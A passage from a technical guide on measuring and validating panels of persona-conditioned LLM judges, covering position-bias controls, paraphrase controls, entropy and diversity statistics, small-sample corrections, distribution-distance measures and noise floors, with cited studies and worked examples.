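The safest approach is to show every judge each pair of responses in both orders and record a preference only if the same response wins twice. The other pairs should count as undecided, and the developer should report how many there are. *Who Judges Matters* points out that this removes some real preferences along with the position bias, because a judge that slightly prefers one response may still reverse its verdict when the order changes.

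If the budget allows only one order per item, all judges should see the same order for a given item, with the order randomized across items. This prevents false disagreement but not false agreement. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) randomized the order separately for every call when its judges ranked five responses. The response in a given position was ranked first between 17.9% and 22.4% of the time, close to the 20% expected without bias. Separate randomization works well for ranking models, because position effects average out over many calls, but poorly for measuring how often judges agree.

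### A 12% flip rate with its controls

In an invented example, a developer gives a judge 400 items, each with two possible verdicts. The order of the responses stays the same except in the swap control. Each row compares a new run with the unconditioned model's first answers.

| What the developer changed | Verdicts that differ | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (asked again) | 16 | 4% |
| Swapped the responses | 32 | 8% |
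| Added an irrelevant persona | 36 | 9% |
| Added the persona | 48 | 12% |
| Added a paraphrase of the persona | 44 | 11% |

The persona flips 12% of verdicts, which is three times the repeat rate but only 3 percentage points more than the 9% that an irrelevant persona flips. The developer shouldn't subtract the other controls as well, because they overlap. For example, the irrelevant persona's 9% already includes noise.

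The 3-point difference is only 12 of the 400 items. Suppose both personas flip the same 18 items, the real persona flips another 30, and the irrelevant persona flips another 18. The standard error of the difference is √(30 + 18 − 12²/400) / 400, or about 1.7 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.4 to 6.4 points. Because the interval includes zero, the developer can't rule out that the real persona flips no more verdicts than the irrelevant one.

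However, a small excess doesn't prove that the persona has no effect. The 30 items that only the persona flipped might flip on every run, while the 18 that only the irrelevant persona flipped might have flipped by chance. The developer would have to repeat both runs to find out.

The last row of the table can also be used to compare the two wordings of the persona. If 32 items flip under both wordings, then 16 flip only under the first and 12 only under the second, so the two wordings give different verdicts on 28 items, or 7%. Two different personas would have to disagree on clearly more than 7% of items before the developer could attribute the disagreement to who the personas are.

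### Relevant, irrelevant and generic roles

Mohtadi, Bernardelle and colleagues (2026) ran a version of the irrelevant-persona control in *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation*. Their judges graded how relevant a document was to a search query, so the evidence comes from relevance judging rather than preference judging.

The unconditioned judge used UMBRELA, a standard prompt for this task. For the other runs, the researchers put "You are acting as" and a role in front of the same prompt. They tested five roles:

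- a persona close to the subject of the query
- an expert in the query's general field
- an "orthogonal" persona, chosen to be unlike the query
- an assessor who checks evidence and sources
- a professional search-quality rater

The orthogonal role is effectively an irrelevant persona. For a query about whether teachers should notify parents about state testing, one such persona was a designer of nightclub interiors. The search-quality rater is close to an empty persona because it mostly restates the task. The researchers took the first three roles from two persona collections, which made eight conditions in total. Six models, all at temperature 0, judged documents for 54 queries in the DL20 dataset and 86 in RAG24.

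Agreement with the unconditioned judge, measured by quadratic-weighted kappa, was highest for Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, and GPT-4o-mini was about as stable. Agreement was much lower for the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Unlike the other large models, GPT-4o showed only moderate agreement in some conditions, especially on RAG24.

Weighted kappa can be high even when many labels change. On a four-grade scale, quadratic weights count a one-grade change as only a ninth of a three-grade change, so a judge can become slightly stricter on many documents and kappa can still be high. Mohtadi and colleagues did find that roles mainly changed how strict the judges were and seldom reversed their verdicts.

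They also measured how much each role changed a judge's agreement with human labels. These are some of the changes in weighted kappa on DL20, with the first two roles drawn from the collection that describes people by their job skills:

| Judge | Close to the query | Orthogonal | Search-quality rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.056 | −0.049 | −0.074 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.153 | −0.140 | −0.148 |
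| Qwen 2.5 72B | +0.020 | +0.039 | −0.024 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.044 | −0.193 | +0.015 |

For GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, a relevant persona, an irrelevant one and a generic rater all reduced agreement with people by similar amounts. All eight conditions reduced it for both models on both datasets. We would expect this if the models were reacting to having a role, regardless of which one. It isn't conclusive, because two judges can move away from human labels in opposite directions. Qwen 2.5 7B responded differently to different roles, but the irrelevant persona had the largest effect.

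The researchers then ranked search systems using each judge's labels. On DL20, systems shifted by an average of 2.1 places from the unconditioned judge's ranking when the generic rater supplied the labels, more than with either version of the field expert (1.5 and 1.8).

The direction of these moves also depended on the model. All six models moved the system in the same direction in only 7 of the 472 combinations of system and persona. If each model had moved every system up or down at random with equal probability, all six would match in about 15 combinations. Some systems didn't move at all, which lowers the number expected by chance, but there is little sign that a persona had the same effect across models.

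The study did not include repeated runs or paraphrased personas as controls. The temperature setting should keep noise between runs low, but some of the differences between roles could come from the exact wording of the personas.

### Two personas or two wordings?

*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) includes the missing paraphrase control, although its personas are the writers of complaints, not the judges. Two models each rewrote the same 1,000 consumer complaints about financial companies in the style of 36 personas, which combined age, location, education and socioeconomic status. The models were told to keep every fact. This gave each complaint two independent paraphrases per persona.

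Three AI systems then chose between no action, a non-monetary remedy and money. One of them, Jev, returns a probability for each option instead of a single answer. Priest used total variation distance to measure how far these probabilities shifted. This is the amount of probability that would have to move between options to turn one set of probabilities into the other.

| Comparison | Mean distance |
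|---|---|
| The same text, scored twice | 0.021 |
| The same text, with the options in reverse order | 0.058 |
| Two paraphrases with the same persona | 0.091 |
| Two paraphrases with different personas | 0.092 |

Changing the persona as well as the wording increased the distance by only 1.1%. The 0.092 in the last row is more than four times the distance between repeated scores, so without the same-persona control it could easily have been mistaken for an effect of the persona.

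This comparison can understate the persona's effect, because the two paraphrases always came from different models, and differences between those models add to both distances. Priest therefore split the variance in Jev's probability of a monetary remedy for a given complaint into its sources. Persona effects that appeared in both models' rewrites accounted for 1.6%, the choice of rewriting model for 47%, and option order and noise for 12%. Most of the remaining 39% was probably paraphrasing, but it could include persona effects that appeared in only one model's rewrites, so 1.6% may be too low.

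A small persona effect would also mean little if the systems' verdicts didn't depend on the text being judged. Priest tested this by adding a documented bank error to some complaints and rewriting others so that the customer was at fault. The difference between these versions was 49 to 387 times as large as the biggest gap between persona groups, depending on the system. Developers of preference judges could run a similar *positive control* by putting an obvious mistake in one response and checking that the verdict changes.

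Priest's personas affected only the style of a text whose facts were supposed to stay the same, and style should have little influence on a remedy. A persona that tells a judge what to value can influence the verdict more directly.

### Consistent answers that depend on the wording

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Coefficients*, used this more direct kind of persona. They adapted models to simulated users for summarizing radiology reports, captioning images and writing stories. Judges given personas supplied the preferences for adapting the models, then compared the results. The persona descriptions read like judging instructions. For example, a ward clinician objects to missing information more than to extra length, while an emergency doctor wants the urgent conclusion first, as briefly as possible. The judges ran at temperature 0 and saw every pair in both orders.

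These personas could change the judge's verdicts a great deal. One experiment compared stories from a model adapted to a children's librarian with stories from one adapted to a literary editor. Among pairs of similar length, the librarian's model won 54 of 55 decided comparisons when the judge had the librarian persona and 5 of 49 when it had the literary persona. Because the stories were similar in length, a preference for shorter or longer ones can't explain the result. But these stories were likely to produce a large difference, since each model had learned from one of the two personas.

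The verdicts were also highly repeatable. The researchers reran the judgments on the same 451 pairs of radiology summaries about thirteen hours later and sorted the verdicts into four outcomes: a win for either response, a tie, or a verdict that depended on the order of the responses. Cohen's kappa between the two runs ranged from 0.90 to 0.97 across personas, and from 0.92 to 0.99 for captions.

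Yet many of these repeatable verdicts depended on which response came first. Order-dependent verdicts made up between 16.5% and 36.3% of the total across the study's comparisons. Showing the responses again in the same order won't reveal this problem, because a judge with a consistent position bias makes the same choice each time.

Shen and colleagues then paraphrased the judges' personas while keeping the adapted models fixed. With the original wording, each persona in all six pairs tested had preferred the model adapted to it. After paraphrasing, this was still true in five of the six pairs.

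The exception was the ward clinician and the emergency doctor, who preferred different models under the original wording. Paraphrasing the ward clinician's description raised the share of order-dependent verdicts from 49.4% to 73.4%. Only 119 comparisons still had a clear winner, and the model the ward clinician had originally preferred won 34.5% of them, so the ward clinician now preferred the same model as the emergency doctor.

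## How spread out are the answers to each item?

A developer can calculate how widely the panel's answers spread on each item from only one answer per persona, without the many extra model calls needed to repeat and paraphrase every judgment. With two labels, A and B, the spread is small when nearly all the personas choose A and largest when half choose each label.

### Several statistics for one split

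*Shannon entropy* measures how uncertain someone would be about the answer of a judge picked at random from the panel. If a share *p*ₖ of the judges choose label *k*, Arora, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions*, define it as

*H* = −Σₖ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ

Base-2 logarithms give the entropy in bits and natural logarithms give it in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits. Entropy is zero when all the judges agree, and with two labels it can't exceed 1 bit. An item that splits 70/30 has an entropy of 0.88 bits, or 0.61 nats.

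*Normalized entropy* is the entropy divided by the logarithm of the number of labels, so it runs from 0 to 1 however many labels there are. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025) used it to score how much people disagreed about whether texts were toxic, offensive or polite. These scores predicted whether a model would agree with a given annotator far better than the annotator's demographics did. Part of this advantage is arithmetic, because the more people disagree, the fewer of them any single answer can match.

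Normalized entropy also depends on which labels the developer counts. An item with votes split 70/30 between A and B scores 0.88 if those are the only labels. If the instructions also allowed a tie and nobody chose it, the same votes score 0.56 when the developer counts the tie as a third label.

The *variance* of a two-label item is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share choosing A. It is 0.21 for a 70/30 split and at most 0.25. On a rating scale, variance also reflects how far apart the ratings are, which entropy ignores. On a 5-point scale, the entropy is 1 bit whether a panel splits evenly between ratings of 1 and 5 or between 3 and 4, but the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is 2 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. Studies that simulate surveys often report the *ratio of the simulated to the human standard deviation*. A ratio below 1 means that the simulated answers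 are less spread out than the human ones.

Simpson (1949), in *Measurement of Diversity*, proposed the sum of squared shares, Σₖ *p*ₖ², as a measure of concentration. It is the probability that two randomly chosen members of a population belong to the same group. For a simulated panel, it is the expected pairwise agreement on an item, which is 0.58 for a 70/30 split. Dividing 1 by this sum gives the *inverse Simpson index*, the effective number of answers the panel uses. It is 1 if everyone agrees, 2 if the panel splits evenly between two labels, and 1.72 for a 70/30 split. Pairwise agreement and the Simpson index therefore carry the same information about an item, so reporting both adds no evidence.

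With two labels, the other statistics add nothing either, because they all rank items in the same order. The variance is half of 1 − Σₖ *p*ₖ², and entropy also depends only on the size of the minority. With three labels, the rankings can differ. Suppose 70% of judges choose A, 15% choose B and 15% call a tie. This item is more divided than an even split between A and B if measured by entropy (1.18 bits against 1 bit), but less divided if measured by pairwise agreement (0.54 against 0.50), because squaring the shares gives less weight to rare answers.

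| Statistic for one item | Clones | Noise, stable and misassigned panels | Even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected pairwise agreement | 1 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Entropy | 0 bits | 0.88 bits | 1 bit |
| Variance | 0 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Answers effectively used | 1 | 1.72 | 2 |

The noise, stable and misassigned toy panels score alike on every row, as they must on any statistic that uses only the label shares.

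### Five raters look more united than their crowd

Human datasets often have only a few raters per item, and entropy calculated from so few answers is usually too low. Suppose five raters come from a crowd that splits 70/30, with a true entropy of 0.88 bits:

| Split among the five raters | How often it happens | Calculated entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 17% | 0 bits |
| 4 to 1 | 39% | 0.72 bits |
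| 3 to 2 | 44% | 0.97 bits |

The sample entropies average 0.71 bits, below the true value of 0.88 bits. Samples that are too even overestimate the true value by only 0.09 bits, while unanimous samples have zero entropy and underestimate it by the full 0.88. Arora and colleagues explain that the observed shares are correct on average, but entropy is a concave function of them (its graph bends downwards), so by Jensen's inequality the average sample entropy is at most the true entropy.

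A simulated panel of 1,000 personas has almost none of this bias. If it split 70/30, like the crowd, it would score 0.88 bits against the five raters' 0.71, and the developer might conclude that the personas disagree more than people do. A panel that split 81/19 would score about the same as the raters and appear to match them, although its minority is much too small.

The bias also appears in real annotations. For *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), Riedler, Orth and colleagues had five people judge whether a statement followed from a short text. Average entropy over 225 items fell from 0.468 to 0.430 bits when the researchers removed one vote per item.

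The *Miller–Madow correction* adds

(*K* − 1) / 2*n*

nats to the calculated entropy, where *K* is the number of labels and *n* is the number of answers. For two labels and five raters, this is (2 − 1) / (2 × 5) = 0.1 nats, or 0.14 bits. In the example above, it raises the average from 0.71 to 0.85 bits, much closer to the true 0.88. The same correction applies to repeated answers from one model, and *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) uses it for sets of five.

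The correction works on averages but can give impossible values for single items. It raises a 3-to-2 split from 0.97 to 1.12 bits, although the maximum with two labels is 1 bit. *K* is also defined in two ways. Arora and colleagues count every possible label, while *Entropy inference and the James-Stein estimator* (2008) counts only the labels that appear in the sample. Under the first definition, five clones who all choose A get 0.14 bits of disagreement that they don't have. Under the second, a unanimous sample gets no correction even if it came from a divided crowd, and the average in the example rises only to 0.83 bits. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Functionals of Discrete Distributions* (2014) states an error bound for the corrected entropy when there are at least 15 answers per possible label. With two labels that means at least 30 raters, so the bound doesn't cover a panel of five.

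More labels make the problem worse. Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, puts the shortfall at around 1 bit when three people label an item and the effective number of labels is between five and ten. More elaborate corrections exist, but they give different results on such small samples. Inoshita used several to estimate the lowest error rate any classifier could reach on an emotion dataset with about 3.4 annotators per text, and the estimates ranged from 26% to 39%.

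Comparing samples of equal size is safer. If each item has five human ratings, the developer can draw five personas at random, calculate the entropy of their answers, repeat this many times and average the results. If the panel and the crowd have the same label shares, both averages will be too low by the same amount.

Another option is to count matching pairs. Simpson showed that their share of all pairs in a sample, which is the formula for raw agreement given earlier, is an unbiased estimate of Σₖ *p*ₖ² for any sample of two or more. In the five-rater example, the three possible splits have pairwise agreements of 1, 0.6 and 0.4, and their weighted average is exactly 0.58. For variance, five raters give an average of 0.168 instead of 0.21, and multiplying by *n*/(*n* − 1) corrects this. The inverse Simpson index can exceed the number of labels if it is calculated from a single item's pairwise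 agreement. A 3-to-2 split has a pairwise agreement of 0.4, which would imply 2.5 effective answers from two labels, so the developer should average the agreement over items before inverting it.

### Averages over items

A developer can also count the *items with no variation*, on which every judge gave the same answer. This count is especially sensitive to the number of judges. Five independent judges drawn from a population split 70/30 on an item would all agree 17% of the time, while 1,000 would practically never all agree. Unanimity is therefore much stronger evidence of homogeneity in a large panel than in a small one. *The Chameleon's Limit* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which also reports the inverse Simpson index, found that all 1,144 personas on one model gave identical answers to 17 of 131 moral questions. If each persona had independently had even a 1% chance of dissenting,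 the probability of a unanimous result on any one of those questions would have been about 1 in 100,000.

The count is useful because the average entropy doesn't show how many items are unanimous. Suppose one panel is unanimous on half of its items and splits evenly on the other half, while another panel splits 89/11 on every item. Both have an average entropy of 0.5 bits. A histogram of the item entropies would show the difference.

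Riedler and colleagues provide a real example of what an average can miss. Their annotators judged each statement twice, first against a text and later against the photograph that the text described. These are the splits among the five annotators on the 225 items:

| Split | Text | Photograph |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 105 | 92 |
| 4 to 1 | 68 | 68 |
| 3 to 2 | 39 | 46 |
| 3 to 1 to 1 | 9 | 11 |
| 2 to 2 to 1 | 4 | 8 |

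Average entropy was 0.47 bits for texts and 0.54 bits for photographs. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, −0.01 to 0.15, includes zero, but entropy was lower for the photograph than for the text on 63 items and higher on 85. On another 22, it stayed the same while the votes went to different labels. On 27 more, the annotators were unanimous both times but chose a different label for each. Entropy is zero in both cases, so it doesn't show that the label changed.

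A simulated panel can go wrong in the same ways. Its average entropy might match the human average while its disagreements fall on the wrong items, or it might unanimously choose B where people unanimously choose A. Comparing spread item by item catches the first error. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) does this by correlating the variance of a model's answers with the variance of human annotations across items. This correlation should accompany a comparison of the overall amount of spread, because a panel with half the human variance on every item would still have a perfect correlation. Neither statistic catches the second error, so the share of answers each label receives must also be compared.

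### One persona at a time, or a crowd in one prompt

Simulated answers are sometimes at least as spread out as human ones. In *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences*, Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026) studied 29 preference tests that organizations had run on an online research platform. Across 78 tasks, 2,073 participants chose the design they liked best from two or more options, such as versions of an app screen or marketing text. The researchers then had GPT-4.1 look at the same designs and simulate the participants.

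In the main simulation, normalized entropy averaged 0.93, against 0.86 for people. With two options, those values correspond to splits of about 65/35 and 72/28, so the simulated participants agreed with each other less than the real ones did. Small-sample bias is unlikely to explain the difference, because the simulation used the sample sizes from the real tests. Even with the extra spread, simulated and real participants favored the same design in only 53% of the tasks.

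In this simulation, the prompt described the whole audience at once (a "mega-persona") instead of assigning a separate judge to each person. The model wrote its answers in batches of 20, which let it vary them to resemble a crowd whether or not it could predict which people would choose which answer.

When the researchers gave the model one individual persona per prompt, as in most panels of persona-conditioned judges, average normalized entropy fell to 0.28. With two options, that is a split of about 95/5. Together, the simulated participants chose an average of 1.82 different designs per task, down from 2.59. The label distribution differed significantly from the human one in 91% of the tasks, compared with 44% for the mega-personas. With the same model and temperature, answers were too evenly split under the mega-personas and far too uniform under the individual personas.

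When Kuric and colleagues replaced the mega-persona's demographics, personality traits and other information with a generic description, entropy hardly changed. The label distribution differed significantly from the human one in 46% of tasks, about the same as before. Most of the spread therefore can't have come from the details about the participants. The researchers tested this only with mega-personas, so these details might matter more when each persona has its own prompt.

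Random sampling doesn't seem to explain the spread either, since lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.2 left entropy at 0.94. The researchers ran the main simulation three times, found that the totals barely changed, and used single runs after that. But stable totals are not evidence of stable personas, because the noise panel's totals would barely change either.

Özkan (2026), in *Distribution-First Population Simulation*, found a similar contrast in survey-style simulation. The personas came from 2,414 Turkish respondents to the World Values Survey. In one experiment, each persona in a group of 40 chose a reaction to a scenario, and the entropy of the group's pooled choices averaged 0.77 nats. When Özkan instead asked the model to state the whole population's distribution in a single call, the average was 1.46 nats. If there are five options, pooling only 40 answers lowers entropy by about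 0.05 nats, which is much too little to explain the gap.

The scenarios had no human answers to compare with the 1.46 nats. On survey questions that did have them, asking for the whole distribution produced too much spread. For three models, the simulated standard deviation was 1.26 to 1.37 times the human one, compared with 0.40 to 0.56 times under the usual method. Some of the apparent collapse in the scenario experiment may therefore be due to the 1.46 nats being too high.

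Özkan also varied the temperature from 0.3 to 1.3, and the ratio stayed near 0.5. The paper's explanation is that the missing variation is between personas, while temperature only adds randomness to each answer. But the standard deviation of pooled answers includes both kinds of variation, so the higher temperatures can't have added much noise. Temperature can make a panel look more varied only if the model already spreads its probability over several answers.

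### Matching the human spread with random flips

Developers noticed early that simulated feedback lacked spread. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) built a simulator that let researchers test ways of training chatbots without paying human raters. The simplest version used a single GPT-4 prompt at temperature 0 as the judge. This judge agreed with the majority of human raters about as often as another human did, but its verdicts were much more consistent than the humans'.

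That consistency affected the training results. The chatbots were trained to score highly on a reward model, which is a model trained to predict the raters' preferences. When the raters were human, the chatbots improved up to a point and then got worse with further training, which is called overoptimization. Chatbots trained on the single GPT-4 judge's verdicts didn't show this, so a researcher relying on that judge would have trained for too long.

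To add variability, Dubois and colleagues pooled 13 simulated annotators with different prompts and examples. Five used GPT-4, four used ChatGPT and four used an older OpenAI model. None had a persona, although two had instructions to prefer longer or shorter responses. For training, the researchers also flipped 25% of the verdicts at random.

They then measured how often one verdict differs from the majority of three others, which they called variance. On an item with a 70/30 split, this measure is 0.39, while the variance defined above is 0.21.

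| Judges | "Variance" in AlpacaFarm |
|---|---|
| Single GPT-4 prompt | 0.10 |
| 13 pooled annotators | 0.26 |
| Human raters | 0.35 |
| 13 pooled annotators with random flips | 0.43 |

The pool's score came near the human level, and overoptimization appeared in the simulator as it had with people. But this score doesn't show whether the simulated annotators had different preferences, because thirteen judges who always agreed would score about 0.33 after the same random flips. That is closer to the human score of 0.35 than either version of the pool came. When Dubois and colleagues compared the annotators with one another, they found that most of the variability in the pool came from the choice of underlying model.

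Random flips were a reasonable choice for AlpacaFarm's purpose, which was to reproduce how training behaves when feedback is inconsistent. Overoptimization seemed to occur with the flips alone, though it was strongest when they were combined with the pool. The noise was a drawback when training a chatbot for actual use. Human raters preferred the chatbot trained on the noisy pool to a reference model 43% of the time, compared with 50% for one trained on the single GPT-4 judge.

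Matching the human spread is not enough for a panel meant to represent different people, as the noise panel showed. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) found in *Item-Mean Surrogates* that fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on people's survey answers raised its spread on new questions from 63% to 93% of the human level, but the fine-tuned model captured less of what set each person's answers apart.

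## How far are the simulated answers from those of real raters?

A panel can have the same spread of answers as people and still favor the wrong responses. To catch this, the developer can measure the distance between the panel's label distribution and the human one on each item. The distance is zero when every label has the same share in both groups, and it grows as the shares differ more. Several distance measures are common, and which of two panels is closer to people can depend on the measure used.

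### Three kinds of distance

*Total variation distance* is the measure that Priest used to compare sets of probabilities. If a share *p*ₖ of people and a share *q*ₖ of personas choose label *k*, it equals

½ Σₖ |*p*ₖ − *q*ₖ|

The distance has no units and runs from 0 to 1. If 70% of people prefer A and every clone does, the distance is 0.30, because 30% of the clones' answers would have to change to match people's.

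*Jensen-Shannon divergence* compares each distribution with a blend of the two, *b*ₖ = (*p*ₖ + *q*ₖ)/2. It builds on the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, KL(*p*‖*q*) = Σₖ *p*ₖ log(*p*ₖ/*q*ₖ), and equals

½ KL(*p*‖*b*) + ½ KL(*q*‖*b*)

This equals the entropy of the blend minus the average entropy of the two distributions. For the clones, the blend is 85/15, with an entropy of 0.61 bits. The people's entropy is 0.88 bits and the clones' is 0, which average to 0.44, so the divergence is 0.17 bits. The maximum is 1 bit (0.69 nats), when the two groups have no labels in common.

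*Jensen-Shannon distance* is the square root of the divergence, or 0.41 for the clones. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions* (2020) uses "JSD" for the distance, while many other studies use it for the divergence. A divergence of 0.04 bits is a distance of 0.2, so readers who confuse the two could badly misjudge a panel.

None of these measures takes the order of the labels into account. *Wasserstein distance* does, by counting how many steps along the scale the answers would have to move. If *P*ₖ and *Q*ₖ are the shares of people and personas who choose label *k* or a lower one, it equals

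Σₖ |*P*ₖ − *Q*ₖ|

The distance between simulated and human answers is measured in steps on the rating scale, so with *K* labels it is at most *K* − 1. If every human rater gives a response 3 out of 5, a simulated panel that always answers 4 is one step away, and a panel that always answers 1 is two steps away.

| Measure | Range on a 5-point scale | Panel that answers 4 | Panel that answers 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
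| Total variation | 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0 to 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Jensen-Shannon distance (from bits) | 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wasserstein | 0 to 4 steps | 1 step | 2 steps |

Only Wasserstein distance shows that the first panel is closer. But it treats all steps on the scale as equally large, and people may not use the scale that way.

With two labels, Wasserstein distance equals total variation. The panel's error on B is the same size as its error on A, so total variation is ½(|*p* − *q*| + |*p* − *q*|) = |*p* − *q*|, where *p* and *q* are the shares of the panel and of the real raters choosing A. The Wasserstein sum has only one nonzero term, which is also |*p* − *q*|. The two measures can differ if the judges can call a tie. With the tie in the middle of the scale, Wasserstein distance counts a change from A to B as two steps and a change from A to a tie as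 one, while total variation counts both changes equally.

Jensen-Shannon divergence does behave differently with two labels, because it is more sensitive to minority answers that the panel misses. If 50% of people and 60% of the panel choose A, the divergence is 0.007 bits. If 90% of people and the whole panel choose A, it is 0.052 bits, about seven times as much, although the shares differ by ten percentage points in both cases.

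Early uses of these measures include two opinion benchmarks that compared survey respondents with the probabilities a model assigned to each answer, not with a panel of judges. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) used Wasserstein distance for 1,498 questions from US polls because most of the answers had a natural order. It divided the distance by its maximum so that questions with different numbers of options would be comparable. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) used Jensen-Shannon distance for 2,556 questions from international surveys. One question asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy was more important. The model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose it. More recently, *Mind the Gap*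 (2026), a study of Asian public opinion, reported both Jensen-Shannon divergence and Wasserstein distance.

### Measure each item before averaging

Both 2023 benchmarks calculated a distance for each question and then averaged the distances. Pooling all the answers first would have hidden errors in opposite directions, because they cancel out. In the toy example, half of the items lean each way. A panel that got every item backwards would have a total variation distance of 0.40 on each item, but its pooled answers would split 50/50, as the people's do, so the pooled distance would be zero.

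Pooling can lower the average total variation, Jensen-Shannon divergence or Wasserstein distance, but never raise it. The problem is especially bad for pairwise preferences, because randomly assigning the letters A and B pushes any panel's pooled shares towards 50/50.

Simulated answers can be compared with a prediction that ignores differences between items. *Beyond Averages* (2026), which simulated shoppers' responses to 12 promotional conditions, includes a baseline that predicts the pooled human distribution under every condition. If a simulation can't beat this baseline, the comparison gives no evidence that it responds to the differences between conditions. For simulated judges, the developer can shuffle the panel's label distributions between items. The distance between the pooled panel and human distributions stays the same, but the average distance per item should rise if the panel's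 labels reflect anything about individual items.

### The noise floor

Distances can't be negative, so chance differences between two samples don't cancel out when the developer averages over items. Even a perfect panel therefore has an average distance above zero, and this noise floor can be large if there are few human raters.

A short derivation gives the approximate floor for Jensen-Shannon divergence. Suppose two samples of *n* and *m* answers come from the same crowd, in which a share *p*ₖ chooses label *k*. Let *d*ₖ be the difference between the two samples' shares of label *k*.

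1. When two distributions are nearly equal, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between them is about half the sum of their squared differences, each divided by *p*ₖ. Each sample differs from the blend by only *d*ₖ/2, so the Jensen-Shannon divergence is about Σₖ *d*ₖ²/8*p*ₖ nats.
2. The average of *d*ₖ² is the sum of the two sampling variances, *p*ₖ(1 − *p*ₖ)(1/*n* + 1/*m*).
3. Substituting this cancels *p*ₖ and leaves Σₖ (1 − *p*ₖ), which equals *K* − 1 because the shares add up to 1.

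The noise floor is therefore about

(*K* − 1)(1/*n* + 1/*m*) / 8 nats

The physics paper *Denoising Diffusion Monte Carlo Electron Densities with Physically Informed Variance Stabilization* (2026) derives almost the same formula for noisy maps of electron density. Its formula has *K* instead of *K* − 1 because the noise is independent between map cells, whereas in a panel, extra votes for one answer leave fewer for the others.

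With two labels, five human raters and 1,000 personas, the formula gives a floor of (1/5 + 1/1,000)/8, or about 0.025 nats (0.036 bits). Nearly all of this comes from having only five raters, so adding more personas would barely lower it. With five labels, the floor is four times as high. The formula is a large-sample approximation, and five raters are too few for it to be accurate. If the crowd splits 70/30, the exact floor for two labels is 0.050 bits, and the average Jensen-Shannon distance is 0.18, which could easily be mistaken for a real mismatch.

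With very few raters, the floor is so high that a homogeneous panel can look better than an accurate one. These are the average distances between a very large panel and human raters drawn from the 70/30 crowd:

| Human raters per item | Total variation, 70/30 panel | Total variation, clones | Divergence, 70/30 panel | Divergence, clones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.27 bits | 0.30 bits |
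| 2 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.14 bits | 0.22 bits |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.05 bits | 0.18 bits |
| Very many | 0 | 0.30 | 0 bits | 0.17 bits |

With one rater per item, the clones have a lower total variation distance than the accurate panel, because a single rater agrees with them 70% of the time. Jensen-Shannon divergence correctly ranks the accurate panel ahead of the clones, but it also favors some homogeneity. A panel that splits 80/20 would have a divergence of 0.26 bits from a single rater, slightly below the accurate panel's.

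Preference data often have few raters per item. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Point Judgment*, trained model judges to match human label distributions, including on MT-Bench, where some comparisons have only one human verdict. They minimized the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the human shares to the judge's. On average, this divergence is lowest for a judge whose probabilities match the crowd's true shares, even with only one rater per item. But it becomes infinite if the judge gives zero probability to a label that any rater chose. Because a few raters still give only a rough picture of the crowd, Chen and colleagues also trained the judge on altered versions of the human shares, choosing the distribution near those shares that the judge matched worst.

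Datasets with many raters per item have a much lower floor. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) describes one such dataset, DICES-350, in which 123 people rated the safety of each of 350 conversations. For this dataset, with two labels and a very large panel, the formula gives a floor of 0.0015 bits.

With large samples, a developer can also test a single item. *Permutation Jensen-Shannon distance* (2022) notes that the rescaled divergence between two large samples from the same distribution follows a chi-square distribution. With two labels, if the panel is accurate, the divergence exceeds 3.84 times the noise floor on only 5% of items. For 100 people and 100 personas, the noise floor is 0.0036 bits and the threshold is 0.014 bits. On an item where people split 70/30, the panel's share would have to be off by about 13 percentage points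 to exceed that threshold. A developer who tests 200 items should still expect about ten false alarms.

Smaller differences take more answers to detect. *Sample complexity bounds for the Jensen-Shannon divergence* (Richter, Ben-Ari and colleagues, 2026) gives the number of answers that is enough to tell which of two known distributions they came from. For a classifier that compares the likelihood of all the answers together, this number is inversely proportional to the divergence, so halving the divergence roughly doubles it.

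The floor also distorts comparisons between groups of different sizes, because small groups tend to look further from their simulated counterparts. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared simulated and real survey answers for demographic groups, some with as few as 15 people. To find the groups that each model matched worst, the researchers resampled the human answers to get a 95% confidence interval for each distance, then ranked the groups by the lower end of the interval. *SimBench* (2025) avoids much of the problem by limiting its comparisons of demographic groups to five large surveys.

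### Comparing people with people

A developer can also estimate the noise floor directly from the human data with a *split-half comparison*. The developer randomly divides the human raters into two halves, measures the distance between the halves' answers, and averages this distance over many different splits. The average shows how far apart two groups of real people are when they differ only by chance. This method works for any distance measure and doesn't require large samples.

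Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, compared simulated answers with 85 people's real scores on two psychological questionnaires, one on belief in a just world and the other on gut feelings about African Americans and European Americans. He simulated the same 85 people in 252 ways, varying the model, its randomness or reasoning effort, the demographic details in the prompt and the grouping of the questions. He then rescaled each questionnaire to a range of 1 and calculated the Wasserstein distance between the simulated and real scores. He also split the real scores randomly in half 2,000 times and calculated the distance between the halves.

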